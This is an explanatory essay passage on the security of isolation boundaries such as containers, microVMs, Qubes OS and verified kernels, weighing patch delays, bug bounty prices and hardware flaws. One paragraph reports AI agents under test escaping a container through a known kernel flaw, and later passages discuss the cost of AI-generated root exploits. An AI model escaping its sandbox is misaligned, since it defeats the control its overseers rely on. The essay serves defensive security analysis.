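A strong type of boundary doesn't guarantee fast updates. Two of the three microVM products were more than a year behind, while Daytona's containers were up to date. Whether Daytona is up to date depends on how an operator installs it. The standard installation gets runc from Docker, but Ubuntu's own runc package lacked fixes for three escape flaws because Ubuntu considered the fixes too intrusive for that release.

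The rule that relates the number of bugs to their lifetime also applies to known flaws. Suppose two exploitable flaws in an engine become public each year, at random times, and a product takes 44 days to install each fix. The product then has an average of 2 × 44/365 = 0.24 known flaws unpatched, and it has at least one about 21% of the time. With a one-day delay, that share falls to about 0.5%.

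Attackers need less skill once a fix is public, because they can study it or reuse a published exploit. In July 2026, AI agents being tested escaped a container through a known kernel flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems*.

### The case against trusting complex software

In 2007, OpenBSD founder Theo de Raadt replied to someone who had written that virtualization seemed to have many security benefits. He described x86 virtualization as adding "another nearly full kernel, full of new bugs" to hardware with poor memory protection. He argued that if programmers can't write secure operating systems, there is no reason to expect them to write secure virtualization software. SOUL_OF_ROOT 55 (2017) reproduces his post on a FreeBSD mailing list, under the title *The history show that Theo de Raadt was right about virtualization?*

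This argument is strongest where virtual machines replace separate computers. Suppose a company moves a well-secured server and a poorly secured one onto the same host. An attacker who takes over the weaker server and escapes from its virtual machine can read the other server's memory and disk without finding a flaw in that server. This wasn't possible when the two ran on separate machines.

Others agreed with part of the argument. A reply in Xen-users' *malicious paravirtualized guests* (2008) accepted that hypervisors have bugs but objected that not every bug is exploitable. etbe's *Xen and Security* (2007) suggested that running a single OpenBSD system as a guest could be safer than running it directly on the hardware, especially if OpenBSD's developers audited the hypervisor. One possible benefit was monitoring the guest's integrity from outside.

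Someone who accepts de Raadt's argument might put the most important data on a separate computer. Separate computers don't share a hypervisor, processor or memory chips, so an attacker on one can't use Januscape or Rowhammer to reach the other.

Even physically separate computers usually have to exchange data. *Software compartmentalization vs. physical separation* (Rutkowska, 2014) gives the example of a user who runs the anonymity software Tor on a separate gateway computer. An attacker on the local network, or one who has taken over the user's laptop, can attack the gateway's network drivers and the code that configures its connection, so the gateway is no more secure than that code.

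Qubes OS, which Rutkowska founded, instead puts the Wi-Fi drivers and related code in their own virtual machine, which passes data to the others through shared memory. The others need much less networking code, so an attacker who takes over the networking machine has fewer ways to attack them. Rutkowska concludes that the complexity of the interfaces matters more than whether the parts run on separate computers. This applies to connected computers; one without a network connection avoids most of these attacks, although USB drives can still carry hostile data to it.

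### Boundaries as a cost to attackers

Rutkowska claims only that Qubes makes attacks harder, not that it is free of flaws. Judging from experience rather than measurements, Rutkowska considered the processor's virtualization features hardest to attack, followed by the hypervisor, with supporting software such as QEMU much easier. Qubes therefore treats QEMU as untrusted and keeps networking out of the virtual machine that controls the system. In such a design, a flaw like PwnEscape would probably give an attacker control of the virtual machine that handles networking, but not of the whole computer.

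Part of this assessment is out of date. Rutkowska wrote that nobody had publicly demonstrated an attack on the processor's basic memory protection, but Meltdown, disclosed in 2018, was such an attack. It supports de Raadt's criticism of the hardware.

Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) say in *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* that people have long recognized dividing software into parts with few privileges as an effective way to limit the damage from exploits, but that it is still not mainstream practice.

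Cloud companies also treat a boundary as a way to make attacks more expensive, and the prizes they offer give a rough idea of how expensive. Techzine reports that Vercel offered $25,000 to $50,000 for a critical flaw in its sandbox and $1,000 to $5,000 for a minor one. Google's top prize for escaping KVM is $250,000. According to OpenNET, contests such as Pwn2Own pay $20,000 to $70,000 for a Linux root exploit, though Childs reports a $7,000 prize for an entry that relied partly on a known bug.

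The contest prizes OpenNET lists are 16 to 55 times the average cost of OpenAI's root exploits, so the size of a prize doesn't show how much an attack costs.

OpenAI's results also suggest that hardening can make exploits considerably more expensive. Only 21 of the 948 root exploits worked in the restricted environment that Google uses for kernelCTF. Dividing the run's $1.21 million cost by 21 gives about $58,000 per exploit, or 45 times the average on ordinary distributions. An attacker who targeted the hardened environment from the start would probably pay less. Still, 21 is a large number for one run, since OpenNET counts 26 successful root exploits in the kernelCTF contest in all of 2026.

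Attackers can also spread the cost of an escape over many victims. One that costs $250,000 to develop and works on 1,000 hosts costs $250 per host. Defenders therefore depend on fast patching, which reduces the number of hosts an attacker can reach. They can also learn from each break. Vercel promised to use the techniques found in its challenge to strengthen its sandbox permanently.

The same boundary may be good enough for one use and not for another. Rutkowska thought side channels posed little risk to the encryption keys on a Qubes desktop, because a person might use the keys only a few times a day. On a server, an attacker may be able to trigger thousands of operations with the same key and measure each one.

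### Small verified boundaries

The best argument for verification is that bugs are getting easier to find, and even a much stronger AI model can't find an overflow that a sound proof rules out.

Shared flaws still limit how safe the boundary can be, however. Suppose a proof removed all risk from bugs in the kernel, but there were a 0.005 probability of a hardware flaw that let an attacker through. The boundary would still fail with a probability of 0.005, and further work on the kernel wouldn't reduce that.

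The main practical limit is that few systems can rely on verified code alone. A cloud server operator, for example, would have to combine it with unverified code and patch that code as usual.

### What the positions disagree about

All three positions accept that complex software has exploitable flaws. Their disagreement is partly about what to compare a boundary with. A hypervisor adds risk if it replaces separate computers, because it gives attackers a new way to get from one system to another. But if it replaces containers on a shared kernel, it reduces risk, because most kernel flaws then affect only the guest. So De Raadt's criticism and the cloud companies' preference for microVMs can both be reasonable.

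People also disagree about how much a single failure matters. A cloud company may accept a small chance of an escape if it can detect the attack, restore the affected systems and replace stolen passwords. Accepting that chance is less reasonable for someone protecting information that must stay secret for decades, because no patch can undo a leak. Such a person has more reason to pay for separate hardware or accept the limits of a verified system.

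The rest of the disagreement is about facts that may change. Treating a boundary as a cost to attackers works only if patches and hardening keep up with them. The average cost of a root exploit in OpenAI's runs fell by more than half between July and October 2026, and in May 2026 some sandbox products were using engine versions more than a year old. If exploits keep getting cheaper, operators who update slowly will be able to rely on their boundaries only to protect data of little value to attackers.

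There is little public evidence that attackers have used virtual machine escapes against cloud customers. No attacks using Januscape or PwnEscape were known when those flaws became public. This gives some support to the cloud companies' approach, but an attacker who escaped would have good reason to keep it secret.
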